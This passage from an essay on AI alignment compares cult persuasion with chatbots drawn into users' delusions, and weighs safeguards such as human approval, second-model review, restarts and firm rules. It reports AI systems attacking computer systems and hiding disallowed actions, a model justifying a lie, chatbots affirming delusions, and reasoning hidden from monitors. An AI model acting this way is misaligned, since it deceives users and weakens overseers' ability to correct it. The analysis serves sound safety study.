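*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

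The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method of training on cases like the test carried over poorly to other situations. Their better methods worked on a limited set of scenarios, mostly in older and smaller models, and they accept that their tests could miss harmful behaviour elsewhere. Teaching a model the reasons for its values is therefore a promising counterpart to teaching a person to defend a belief, but it is not yet dependable.

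An AI can also use reasons as excuses. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution*, one reader worries that Claude could justify a lie by saying it was necessary to prevent a catastrophe. Some of Anthropic's staff might believe this justification, and the company would then fail to treat the lie as a warning. If Anthropic had trained Claude simply to obey, everyone could recognize a breach. This is a good argument for keeping some plain rules alongside the reasons.

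### Consulting someone outside the conversation

A chatbot usually has no equivalent of a recruit's friends outside the group. The only person in the conversation is the user, who may be persuading the chatbot or may be developing the same delusion.

A developer can require another person's approval before a model does anything drastic, such as sending money or deleting records. That person can check facts missing from the conversation. But nobody can approve every sentence in an ordinary chat, and the reviewer may rush or trust the model too much.

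A second model is cheaper, though it may share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose a model wrongly approves a harmful request 10% of the time. If three models make independent mistakes, a majority will approve it 2.8% of the time. If all three are copies that make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. The copies count as one witness, like the ten followers who repeat their leader's claim. Models from different companies probably share fewer weaknesses, but they learn from much of the same text.

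A fresh copy has the advantage of not having seen the flattery or the earlier concessions. It could lose this advantage if it received the whole transcript, since the chatbots in *DelusionEval* behaved badly when they continued other people's conversations. Giving it a short, neutral description of the proposed action would be safer, but the description may be slanted if it is written by a model that the user has already won over.

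Letting several models argue does not clearly help. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions to debate made the models' characters less stable.

Lu and colleagues suggest using their scale to monitor models in use, which could serve the same purpose as a friend who notices that someone has changed. Such internal checks may become more important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a reviewer who reads only the text would miss more of what led to a decision.

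### Pausing and restarting

A month at home can help a guest at a recruitment workshop, but a pause alone does not help a language model. The model computes nothing between messages, and its context contains the same text when the conversation resumes. For the model to benefit, a developer would have to make it use the pause, for example to search for rebuttals.

For an AI model, starting a new conversation is similar to leaving a group, but far easier. A model has no home or friends to lose, and there is no evidence that it feels lonely or is reluctant to waste past effort. It may still produce replies that look like commitment, because it learned from text by people who do have these feelings and because its own earlier statements stay in the context until a new conversation begins.

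If Mehta and colleagues are right about what sustained the delusions, restarting the conversation should remove the strongest influence. They did not test this, but they recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid harmful replies and whether they can recover after giving one.

Starting a new conversation can also fail to interrupt a delusion. The 19 people in the logs often started new ones. They had 4,761 conversations between them, half of which contained no more than 14 messages. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. A product that saves notes about its users could carry a delusion over in the same way, without anyone intending it.

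Starting a new conversation also erases good corrections, so a model that a user has talked out of a mistake may make it again.

### Firm against argument, firm against correction

Tan and colleagues found that training a model only to resist persuasion can make it reject good corrections too. If training had given the model a bad value, this resistance would make that value harder to correct.

One reply is to make a model firm about what it does while leaving its beliefs open to change. The constitution's absolute rules restrict Claude's actions, so a user could convince Claude that a rule is mistaken, and Claude could say so without breaking it. Developers can correct a model by retraining it, without having to win an argument. They do need the model not to obstruct them, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to prioritize this for now because its training may have left it with mistaken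 beliefs or flawed values.

This reply works best for actions that are easy to tell apart from opinions, such as releasing a computer virus. It works less well for chatbots, because most of what they do is talk. In the delusion logs, the harm came largely from statements, such as telling a user that their idea would change history. A firm rule against making a particular claim would also stop the model from accepting that claim if it turned out to be true.

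Rules about how a chatbot treats people avoid some of this difficulty. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic interest in users or misrepresent their own sentience. A chatbot could follow at least the first rule without deciding whether a user's theory of physics is correct.

A persuader may also redescribe an act instead of challenging the rule against it, as Vincent's captors did when they called his everyday remarks "intelligence". A user could similarly tell a model that an attack on a power station is a safety drill. Refusing to argue about the rule would not help a model that didn't recognize that it applied, so even absolute rules depend on some understanding of their purpose.
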